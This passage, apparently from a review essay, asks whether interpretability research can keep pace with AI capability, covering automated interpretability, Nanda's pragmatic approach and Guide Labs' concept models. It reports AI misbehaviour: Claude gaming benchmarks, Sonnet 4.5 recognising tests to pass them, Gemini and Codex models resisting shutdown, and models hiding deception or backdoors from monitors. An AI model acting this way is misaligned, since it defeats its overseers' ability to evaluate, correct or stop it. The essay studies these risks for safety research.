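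In the interview, Leike had conceded that the metric had many problems and was a proxy for whether a person would think an explanation good. The audit doesn't undermine his idea that AI can check the results, because AI did much of the auditing. GPT-3.5 wrote the test sentences and judged which text fit, and Huang and colleagues found over 95% of the sentences valid when they checked by hand. But the idea of testing for false positives didn't come from AI. Atkinson and Feucht conclude that the hard parts of interpretability are primarily conceptual, because nobody knows which units to explain or what form an explanation should take. If they are right, more of the labour GPT-4 supplied in 2023 won't be enough, and AI would have to contribute the concepts as well.

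### Amodei's race

In his 2025 essay, Amodei also hopes that interpretability can catch up with AI, but he doesn't expect this to happen by itself. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI models that would detect tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, and gaps in ability. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again.

Amodei relies partly on automation. Anthropic was already using AI to name the features it found, which he calls autointerpretability. People were still finding circuits by hand, such as the one that leads from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Amodei expected models to contain millions of circuits, so Anthropic was also working on automating the search for them. As evidence that the tools could be useful in practice, he pointed to an exercise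 in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

The dates are the uncomfortable part. His bet puts reliable diagnosis between 2030 and 2035, which is three to nine years after the dates he gave for extremely powerful AI. Anthropic's 2027 goal was more ambitious than his bet, and he made three requests to help close the gap:

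- He asked other AI companies, naming Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more resources into interpretability, and urged academics, independent researchers and especially neuroscientists to join the field.
- He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He thought it too early to require the tests themselves.
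- He asked for export controls on advanced chips to China. Democracies could then "spend" some of a one- or two-year lead on getting interpretability ready before building the most powerful systems.

Anyone who thought understanding rises automatically with capability would have little reason to want that extra time. Amodei also cautioned that developers should be very hesitant to train production models on what interpretability tools show, because a model might then learn to look healthy to those tools. The tools remain an independent test if they are used sparingly and kept out of training. In January 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had made a great deal of progress in looking inside its models.

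### Automating whatever can be checked

Jacob Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, made a more specific version of the case in 2025. He argued that AI can automate research where a program can check progress, and that this is true of interpretability but not of much of alignment. Researchers can't write a metric for a concept they haven't defined, such as corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people correct it). But he thought they could measure progress in interpretability by testing whether looking inside a model helps with some other task.

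His definition of interpretability is correspondingly broad. It covers any method that uses a model's internals and beats methods that only observe its behaviour, whether or not a person can follow it. He proposed to train AI agents to invent such methods, as follows:

1. One agent develops a method, using a set of practice tasks.
2. The method runs once on the subject model and stores what it finds. The compute for this step doesn't count against it.
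3. A second agent attempts new tasks that the first has never seen, once with the stored findings and once without.
4. The first agent's reward depends on how much the findings helped.

For a new task $t$, let $p$ be the second agent's performance and $c$ the compute it uses. The reward is the average over tasks of

$$R_t\,(\,p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}},\;\; c_{\text{without}} - c_{\text{with}}\,)$$

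and it rises with both terms. The compute term is there because an agent could solve most of these tasks without any interpretability, given enough brute force, so better performance alone wouldn't show much. Withholding the test tasks stops the first agent from building a narrow detector for each one.

One task is to estimate the best performance a model could reach through better prompting. Another is to predict how widely a jailbreak will work. A search that uses a lot of compute can confirm either answer, so the tasks don't need an AI judge, whose quirks the agents would learn to exploit. Pfau thought that around 25 tasks might be enough. These tasks are a better test than the 2023 score because they reward an explanation for what it lets someone do, not for how plausible it sounds. Pfau did worry that the compute term might work only if tuned precisely, and that tuning it could take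 too many resources.

His forecast starts from the length of task that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. He expected this length to double every 100 to 250 days, and he expected that inventing new approaches to interpretability would require agents that can handle tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours. With 66% confidence, he predicted that open-ended interpretability research would be automated between 2027 and 2030.

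More recent figures allow a rough check of Pfau's range. OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which puts their current limit at about three hours. At Pfau's rates, they would reach forty hours, 3.7 doublings away, between late 2027 and spring 2029. They would reach a thousand hours, 8.4 doublings away, between early 2029 and mid-2032. His range still looks reasonable if forty hours is the right threshold, but it is probably too early if inventing new approaches takes agents that can work for months. Three hours may also be an overestimate, since researchers chose the tasks.

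Pfau was much less confident that people would understand the result. He gave credences for where progress would level off, assuming the automated search succeeded at all:

| Outcome | Credence |
|---|---|
| Full decompilation of the network into concepts that match human ones | 5% |
| General structures, such as circuits or features, that account for much of the model's performance | 35% |
| A collection of task-specific tools that give people no systematic insight | 25% |
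| Methods that only use the model's behaviour beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

In the 35% case, he imagined an explanation falling short of the full model by roughly the improvement that a tenfold increase in compute brings. That would help distinguish a model that fails on purpose from one that just fails. He doubted that it would reveal a model scheming towards a long-term goal if the goal extended well beyond any text the method had trained on. He thought only full decompilation would come close to solving alignment. Although he was a leading optimist about automating interpretability, he gave full decompilation, which is what people usually mean by "understanding the model", a 5% chance.

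An alignment experiment in August 2026 gave evidence that AI does well when a program scores its work, though it didn't cover interpretability. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, with benchmarks measuring progress. Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the misbehaviour. For deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, they closed 85% on average, after more than 150 attempts in one run. Six experienced safety researchers closed 20%, but they couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, so the comparison is unfair to them. Anthropic excluded 2.4% of Claude's runs for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A benchmark that rewards real progress will also reward some cheating, so somebody has to catch it during a long unsupervised search.

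### What Leike and Pfau wrote in 2026

Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that he was more optimistic than ever. Claude was writing almost all of the research code, doing most of the transcript reading and running audits of other models, so AI was taking on research work much as he had predicted. But in an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which implies a speed-up of at least 1.1 to 1.3 times. The hope in the 2023 plan was for 100 or 1,000 times.

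He also reported little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success, after Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on them. He listed several areas of alignment research in which researchers can measure progress, and interpretability wasn't one of them. For the rest, he suggested writing a scoring guide and refining it until it was hard to game. He still answers the difficulty of aligning superintelligence with a bootstrapping argument. In his view, people only have to build an automated researcher that they can trust and that is as good as they are, and it can then solve the problem if they could have.

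Pfau thought Leike was underestimating how errors add up. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, but copies of one model, or of a few closely related ones, tend to make the same mistakes. The fuzzy judgments also can't be separated out and checked, because they occur throughout the workflow, even in an agent's choice of what to plot and which patterns to mention. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and simulated the neurons, so a blind spot could have affected both steps. In May 2026, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues including Pfau, argued that even agents that don't intend sabotage could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments.

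Pfau's 2025 scheme avoids some of this criticism because its withheld tasks test what a method can do, however many doubtful choices went into building the method. But none of his example tasks involves a model with a hidden long-term goal, so someone would still have to judge whether a method that scores well would find such a goal.

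## The case that complexity outruns interpretation

Some of the best-known critics of interpretability don't say that it will fall behind. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computation in detail. His 2025 post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues against a view he used to hold, that studying a model's internals is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks that no current approach will give such safeguards for superintelligence, where "highly reliable" means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. But in the same post he calls scaling "a tractable problem", though one that would probably take a lot of AI labour.

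Critics often conflate two claims that Nanda separates. One is that people can explain less of what matters in each new generation of models. The other is that no amount of work can show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. Researchers can't prove the absence of a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger) even in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so a lack of proof doesn't mean that interpretability is falling behind.

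Four arguments support the view that the gap between model complexity and interpretation is widening: larger models contain too much to explain, their concepts may have no human names, what remains unexplained may be what matters, and the model that writes the explanations also needs to be explained.

### More parts and more combinations

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) called the hope of listing all of a model's features and checking the list for dangerous ones "doomed from the start". Because of superposition, researchers would have to check every set of neurons rather than each neuron individually, and a layer with 4,000 neurons has $2^{4000}$ sets, a number with about 1,200 digits.

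That calculation has held up poorly, because dictionary learning learns a list of features instead of searching through sets of neurons. Within a year, Anthropic had learned such a list for Claude 3 Sonnet. Segerie later wrote that he was "genuinely surprised" by how well SAEs worked and that he may have been wrong about listing features. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had warned him in a comment on the 2023 essay that "Big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine before those breakthroughs". Ngo was right in this case, but the same argument could be made for almost any research programme, and it doesn't help predict how fast this one will move.

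Segerie's other objection, that danger may come from combinations of features, has held up better. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns, and the feature alone isn't enough to tell which. He compared features to atoms, since you can tell little about how dangerous a substance is from how dangerous its individual atoms are. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, probably consists of ordinary pieces such as the date, the location and what the user wants. No piece looks alarming, and removing any of them would make the model worse at its job. If the danger is in the combinations, an explainer has to examine those too, and the number of groups of three or more grows even faster than the number of pairs.

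In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the writer Laura Hiscott argue that AI models, like the weather and the brain, are complex systems whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists study the weather without tracking every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress a model with terabytes of weights into an explanation that a person can hold in mind, perhaps a kilobyte long, which would be a billionfold reduction. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

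People who doubt that interpretability can keep pace cite the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind said it was deprioritising sparse autoencoders (SAEs) after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in user requests. Late that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team reported disappointment with ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, including its own, and said that most techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summed up Nanda's view of the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

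Agents add complexity that a count of features doesn't capture. A person needs hours to read a circuit even for a short prompt, and an agent may write hundreds of thousands of tokens in one job. The longer an agent works, the more computation there is to explain, even if the model stays the same size.

The best reply to this case is that most of the possible combinations never occur, so an explainer that examines the model on actual inputs, as circuit tracing does, has far fewer to explain. No one has to hold the whole explanation in mind, either. An AI system could store an explanation the size of a library and look up the parts that bear on a question, much as engineers use an airliner's documentation. Only the answer a person reads would have to fit within the kilobyte limit.

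Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves offer a way round the quantity problem. They favour representation engineering, which starts from patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them directly. They argue that a model's organisation matters more than its parts, since models often behave much the same with entire layers removed. If they are right, the number of high-level patterns that matter may grow much more slowly than the number of features.

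The reply defeats the claim that there is too much to explain at any level of detail. Whether interpretation keeps pace still depends on how fast the combinations that do occur multiply, which has to be measured. Quantity may not be the main obstacle, though. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) says that exhaustive maps of a model's features scale badly and that even a complete map wouldn't be enough. Neuroscientists still can't explain how the worm *C. elegans* works, even though they have mapped every connection in its nervous system, which has only about 300 neurons.

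### Concepts without words

Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, so that even a model's notion of sentiment isn't quite the human one. They reject the view that the two will converge as models improve. Models may have seemed to converge with people while they were approaching human level, but superhuman models "will likely widen the communication gap", because people by definition don't yet know how to do what those models can do. Their example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players. AlphaGo won, and they say the general idea behind the move remains unknown.

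Segerie quoted a blunter version, "The AI does not think like you do", from a list of reasons for pessimism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. On this view, there may be no explanation that a person could understand. Segerie said he didn't fully agree with everything on the list but thought it deserved more discussion.

The most developed version is recent. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, write $M$ for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. What remains is

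$$X = M \setminus H$$

and they call its members xeno-representations. They argue that there is plenty of room for them. Treat an activation as a list of real numbers. Any yes-or-no property of activations then corresponds to a set of points, namely those that have the property. Cantor's theorem implies that there are uncountably many such sets. But there are only countably many finite descriptions, because one could list every finite string of symbols in order. Most properties therefore have no description in any language.

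This argument proves less than it seems to, because it applies equally to a thermometer. Most sets of temperatures have no finite description either, and that doesn't make temperature mysterious. Almost all the sets in question are arbitrary collections of points that no model would use. Real networks store numbers to finite precision, so every set has a description, though it may be impossibly long. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models use any representations outside human concepts is an empirical question. They expect a large overlap between the models' representations and human concepts, because language models learn mostly from human text.

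Pierucci and colleagues suspect that researchers keep finding familiar concepts because of the methods they use. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, needs labelled examples of a concept that somebody has already named. Researchers usually judge even unsupervised methods by whether the results receive sensible labels. OpenAI's 2023 experiment on GPT-2 had this problem, since a neuron whose meaning GPT-4 couldn't put into words would have scored as badly as a neuron with no clear meaning. Low scores are therefore compatible with alien concepts, but they aren't much evidence for them.

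Researchers can still study a representation without having a word for it, and this is the strongest answer to the abstraction argument. Pierucci and colleagues propose three tests for a candidate:

- Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined range of inputs.
- Changing it changes the model's computation or behaviour in a consistent way.
- The verbal labels stay vague or keep changing while the structure itself stays put.

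Earlier work on SAEs found that a latent can track a recognisable feature of the input but have little effect on the computation, so it is essential to test a latent's effects as well as its triggers. Effects can also be informative when triggers aren't, as with the reputation latent in Gemma 2 9B.

This reply works for detection and intervention. If researchers found a nameless direction that made an agent hide its errors whenever they strengthened it, they could watch for it and suppress it. But they would lack a basis for predicting its effects in situations they hadn't tried. A good name provides that basis, because someone who knows that a direction stands for refusal can guess how it will affect the model's response to a new kind of request. A list of observed effects supports much weaker guesses, especially in the unusual situations that safety researchers care about.

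People can also learn new concepts from models. In a 2023 study that Hewitt and colleagues describe, Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title. Hewitt and colleagues want people to learn models' concepts more generally by coining words for them. In a proof of concept, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary, including one for the model's own idea of a good answer, without changing its weights. Using that word in a prompt produces the kind of response the model rates highly.

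Schut and colleagues note that a learner can pick up a concept only if it lies just beyond what the learner already understands, which is why they worked with chess champions. If a machine were further ahead of the champions, there might be nobody who could learn its concepts. Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept at length in existing words, which makes much of the abstraction argument a question of how long the descriptions are and how much effort they take.

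The argument is therefore a bigger problem for human understanding than for AI explainers. Two models might share a distinction that neither could explain to a person. The bootstrapping argument could then hold among models while people fell further behind.

### The part left over

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to deal with cases that no simple rule covers, and that any summary loses these cases first. They write that "edge cases, and how a system responds to them, are often where risks arise." Nanda asks whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model, and how anyone would know they hadn't missed it.

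SAE training makes this worse. Suppose an SAE trains on ten billion tokens. A feature present on one token in a hundred appears 100 million times, while one present on one token in a billion appears about ten times. Omitting the rare feature barely affects the reconstruction error, so the SAE will probably omit it. A dictionary that contained 99% of a model's features would therefore have much less than a 99% chance of containing a particular rare one.

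The mechanism behind a dangerous behavior may not be active in anything researchers examine. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, who points out that a deceptive model doesn't have to be thinking about deception. Just as a factory-cleaning robot needs no plan for waking up in a jungle, a model that would seize power given the chance needn't have considered it beforehand. Inspecting its activations on ordinary tasks would then reveal no plan, because none would exist yet. The unexplained part of a model is also not a random sample of it. Nanda thinks a capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that particular tools can't read it.

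A commenter on Nanda's post replied that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they can run only that part, "leaving out the possible deception circuit" in the remaining 0.1%. The reduced model might be useful enough to do further interpretability research, or to serve as a trusted overseer while people work on the rest. A partial explanation would then be enough to give assurance, because the parts nobody understood would have been removed.

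Other commenters agreed with the idea in principle but doubted that it would work in practice. One said that explanations so far capture only about 20% to 50% of the small parts of a model they are meant to explain. Another worried that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information its labels miss, through the exact strengths of its latents or through latents that are mislabeled, and that many individually sensible pieces could still combine into something bad. Similarly, the replacement models used in circuit tracing often make different predictions from the original model when their error terms are removed. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument also implies that if the discarded part of a model handles the edge cases, the stripped-down model will be least competent on the hardest cases. The stripped-down model is a good research target, but it isn't yet a working safeguard.

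A more modest reply is that no single method has to give certainty. Nanda recommends a portfolio of imperfect checks, in which interpretability is useful as long as it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of deceptive models and a check on internals misses 50%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss only 15%. The combined miss rate is higher if models that fool one check are more likely to fool the other, which is the most worrying case. Still, partial coverage can be useful.

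Interpretability still cannot prove that a model is safe. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that finding a deceptive mechanism would be evidence of misalignment, but failing to find one tells us little. There may also be a mathematical barrier, since it is possible in principle to build a network whose bad behaviour is as hard to find as a secret key is to guess. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts this but argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, because training finds learnable algorithms, and those are unlikely to look like good cryptography. Methods that reliably catch the deceptions that do arise may therefore still exist.

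That is a sound answer to the claim that interpretability is impossible in principle. It is less reassuring about a backdoor planted on purpose, because ordinary training would not necessarily find one. The mathematical barrier would apply to small models as well as large ones, so it concerns what can be proved rather than whether interpretability can keep pace. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, and mistaking a high coverage score for a proof would be an example.

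### An explainer that nobody has explained

AI labour is the usual answer to the quantity problem, but an explainer capable enough to understand a frontier model will probably be a frontier model too, with internals that are just as opaque. Nanda calls AI labour "another source of error and uncertainty". In 2023, Segerie called automating interpretability "potentially harmful". His most extreme case was an AI that could rewrite GPT-4 as readable, modular code. He thought this would already take more than human-level intelligence, and that the result could help AI systems improve themselves.

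Labs have since built models far more capable than GPT-4 for reasons unrelated to interpretability, so holding back automated explanation would no longer prevent such systems from being built. Segerie has also softened his position. He later called the automatic naming of Claude's features a good example of automated research and said it hadn't been very dangerous, though he remained uncomfortable with handing alignment research as a whole to autonomous agents.

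An explainer could be wrong or dishonest. The most obvious risk of error is with activation decoders, models that describe activations in words. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that such a model "can hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor". A fluent but invented account of a model's thoughts could do more harm than no account, because people would act on it.

In a bootstrapping scheme, errors and dishonesty can also pass from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation of AI vets the next, and each vetting has a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that ten in a row are all sound is

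$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

if the failures are independent. The 95% is only for illustration, but the chain weakens with length unless people can check some of its links from outside. One commenter on Nanda's post feared that even oversight that worked 99.999% of the time would hand judgment to AI systems in ways that brought new alignment failures.

People can check an explanation without trusting whoever wrote it, just as a mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how it came about. Researchers can test a label against what the latent actually does. This works well against honest mistakes if the tests are good, though the 2023 scores for GPT-2's neurons show how much a poor test can miss. A dishonest explainer is harder to catch this way, because it could accurately describe everything it mentions and omit one mechanism. Its labels would pass every test, and to find the omission,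 someone would have to search the model independently, which is the work the explainer was supposed to do. Having several explainers of different origins search the same model would help, if they didn't share blind spots or reasons to conceal the mechanism.

Nanda is less pessimistic about AI labour than the title of his post suggests. He says he can't reason well about "Thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center", but he thinks something like it is reasonably likely before superintelligence arrives. He adds in a footnote that highly reliable safeguards, if they are possible at all, would probably have to come from AI systems that are not yet superintelligent and that people have sufficiently aligned or controlled. That condition is hard to establish through interpretability alone, because the AI systems doing the interpreting would have to be used to check themselves. It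 is easier to meet if people can control the first such systems in other ways, such as by restricting what they can do.

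## The case that models need not be explained in full

Unlike both sides of the argument so far, a third view holds that most of what a model contains need not be explained, by people or by AI. Some researchers want to answer a short list of safety questions about an ordinary model, using whatever method works, and leave the rest unexplained. Others want to train models differently, so that less needs explaining afterwards. In the growth model, the first group aims to keep $a$ near 0, while the second would move some of the compute from interpretation to training.

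### Answering particular questions

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made the best-known case for the first version in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team has given up on near-complete reverse engineering. It instead starts each project from a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal that would help advanced AI go well. It then picks a "proxy task" that has an objective result and can be attempted on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would change the researchers' minds about how close they are to the goal. One example is predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour.

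The team's leading example comes from Anthropic's usual alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Interpretability researchers led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the activations that tracked this awareness. Subtracting it while the model ran, a technique called steering, raised the rate to about 8%. The researchers did this without a map of the model's other features.

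Another explanation Nanda's team considers is that the direction had concepts related to misalignment mixed into it, so subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The team doesn't believe this happened, but targeted reading always has this risk because nobody knows everything a direction represents.

The same outlook explains why the team gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority. It had spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. Proxy tasks were more informative, and the results were mostly disappointing. The team had predicted that a classifier built on SAE latents would handle unfamiliar text better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly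 at removing knowledge from models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for the change of direction using the example of Sonnet 4.5, where SAEs didn't beat simple steering. The team still thinks SAEs are useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

Sometimes the best way to explain a model's behaviour is to read its reasoning and change its prompt, without examining its internals. While working through a series of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. Another research group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted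 shutdown with the same fix, and Nanda's team couldn't investigate why because those models are closed.

The team thinks that a network has some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors driving its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics. It is prepared to ignore the tail or limit what the tail can do. Hendrycks and Hiscott would say that the risks are in the tail. The successes so far can't settle the disagreement, because dangers arising from the tail would be the hardest for these methods to find.

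### Knowing what to look for

Steering and probes work only on concepts researchers have already thought of. Nanda's team accepts this and still recommends SAEs for discovering unexpected ones. For example, researchers have used SAEs to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team thinks building a dataset for it works better.

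The pragmatic approach therefore still needs discovery, which is the part of the work that might grow with the model. How fast it grows depends on how often researchers must add a question to the list. One recent addition is whether a model is aware of being tested. Researchers had theorised about this for years, but before 2025 they had seen little more than models remarking that a question looked like a test. Then test awareness made a standard alignment evaluation unreliable. An addition like this every year or two would keep $a$ far below the values that come from counting features. But the clue was a misbehaviour rate of exactly 0%, and researchers might not have looked if the model had recognised its tests and still misbehaved occasionally.

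Nanda himself hopes for fairly high coverage, much more than a short list. In his 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said he hoped to pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps.

The proxy tasks can also mislead. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a related problem with incentives. Interpretability methods take extra work but compete against baselines that only look at behaviour, so the research that survives is the research that beat the baseline, which may not be the research that produced understanding. A commenter on the original post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change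 the world before inventing them.

The team replies that some researchers should keep doing curiosity-driven work, but that too many already do. The team also assumes that very capable AI may arrive soon. If it doesn't, the objection is stronger, because a deeper theory would have time to become useful.

Even when targeted reading works, it may not help anyone correct the model. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model, 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. The model flagged 45% of the hazards. A linear probe on its activations did far better, scoring a hazardous case above a harmless one 98% of the time. But the best steering method got the model to flag only 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, and made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

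The 98% probably overstates how well the probe recognises hazardous cases. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of a case would score about 83%. Still, a probe can be useful without correcting the model, because it can alert a person who decides what to do.

### Concepts built in during training

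The second version of the view changes the model itself. Guide Labs does this by making it use a fixed vocabulary of concepts. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes the procedure:

1. Software extracts hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merges them into just over 33,000 concepts. These cover subject matter, tone, demographics and alignment.
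2. A small model labels the training text with these concepts, one chunk at a time. There are about 11 billion chunks, and a typical chunk of web text is around 150 tokens long.
3. The concept module, just before the output, splits the final activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each labelled concept. $\hat{u}$ is a weighted sum of directions for concepts that the model discovers by itself. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports about 100,000 of these concepts. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever is left over.

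4. While the model learns to predict text, three extra penalties push it to detect the right concepts in each chunk, to make the discovered concepts account for what the labelled ones miss, and to stop the two groups from duplicating each other.

The model's last step is linear, so the score it gives to each possible next token is also a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score}(y) = w_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; w_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; w_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

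where $w_y$ is the list of output weights for token $y$. Anyone can therefore see how much "legal language", say, contributed to the choice of a word. Guide Labs stresses that this breakdown is exact. But it would be exact even if the concepts were useless, because the residual is by definition the difference between the activation and the concepts. What matters is how small the residual is. Guide Labs tried removing it, and the loss of capability was large enough that it put the residual back.

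### What the four measures show

To forecast how readable larger models will be, Guide Labs fitted each of its four measures to the law

$$m(C) = e \pm A\,C^{-\beta}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $e$ is the value the measure approaches as compute grows, $A$ sets how far away it starts, and $\beta$ sets how fast it closes the distance. The sign is plus for measures that should fall and minus for those that should rise. A second version of the law replaces $C$ with separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount of data. Guide Labs fitted both to small models and then checked the forecasts against Steerling-8B, its 8-billion-parameter model:

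| Measure | Better if | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and discovered concepts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of output scores passing through concepts | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concepts' directions and their names (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

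Three of the four forecasts are close under either law. Guide Labs says the fourth measure, overlap, came out better than predicted, but that is true only of the first law's prediction. The second law fits the small models much better, explaining 94% of the variation in overlap between them, but Steerling-8B's overlap was two and a half times what that law predicted.

The training recipe was part of the problem. Overlap stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the final third. By then the training schedule, which hid more and more of the input text, had reached its hardest stage, and the model had to rely more on its own guesses about which concepts were present. Guide Labs had tested its choices on a 1-billion-parameter model, where the problem didn't show up.

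The two laws also make different predictions about the residual. Under the first, all of the output would eventually pass through concepts. With the fitted $\beta$ of 0.134, halving the residual's share of Steerling-8B's output scores, from about 12% to 6%, would take roughly 180 times as much training compute, and reducing it to 1% would take more than 100 million times as much. Under the second law, the share passing through concepts levels off at about 0.86, so the residual never disappears. The results from the small models aren't enough to determine which law is right.

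Three of the four measures track things the training penalises directly, so it isn't surprising that larger models do better on them. Guide Labs itself says these three test "the specific interface that the architecture was trained to provide". The fourth is better evidence, because nothing in training rewards it directly. An AI judge looks at the words that a concept's direction makes more likely and rates how well they fit the concept's name. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5, which is a little below both forecasts but still suggests that most of the names are meaningful.

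The other measures also leave room for much that people don't understand. The share passing through concepts includes the discovered ones, which start out unnamed. Guide Labs also used the same 33,000 labelled concepts for every model size, so the trend shows larger models getting better at using a fixed vocabulary. If larger models represent more than the vocabulary covers, someone has to extend it. In the growth model, keeping the vocabulary fixed amounts to assuming that $a$ is 0 for the labelled part. Steerling-8B has roughly 130,000 concepts in all, compared with 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

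The module also reads only the last activation, just before the output. A forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* raised the worry that training a model to look interpretable might produce a list of concepts that have no effect on the model's decisions. The concepts do affect the last step, since the output scores are a sum that includes them, but they don't show how the earlier layers produced them. A model could plan something over 30 layers and still give the module an ordinary list of topics.

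Steering is a tougher test, because changing a concept must change what the model writes. On a late checkpoint, Guide Labs added the directions of 72 randomly chosen concepts to the activations. The concepts appeared in the text more strongly than when Guide Labs requested them in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale of 0 to 2), but the quality of the writing fell from 1.59 to 0.97. About a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. Guide Labs blamed the lack of steering during training and included a steering phase in a further 150 billion tokens of training.

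The outside evidence is no better. Basu and colleagues also ran their medical cases through Steerling-8B, which was released in February 2026. Changing the concepts most associated with hazards corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong, which was statistically no different from changing concepts at random. This was a hard test for a general-purpose model, and Basu and colleagues describe its concepts as medical when most aren't. But the main advantage of this approach is supposed to be that users can correct the model by changing its concepts. Julius Adebayo, co-founder and chief executive of Guide Labs, argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* that reverse engineering had "failed to deliver systems we can reliably steer and understand", but on these results his company hasn't delivered one either.

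### Models with almost no connections

In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole activation, which makes its role hard to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took the more drastic approach of training models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

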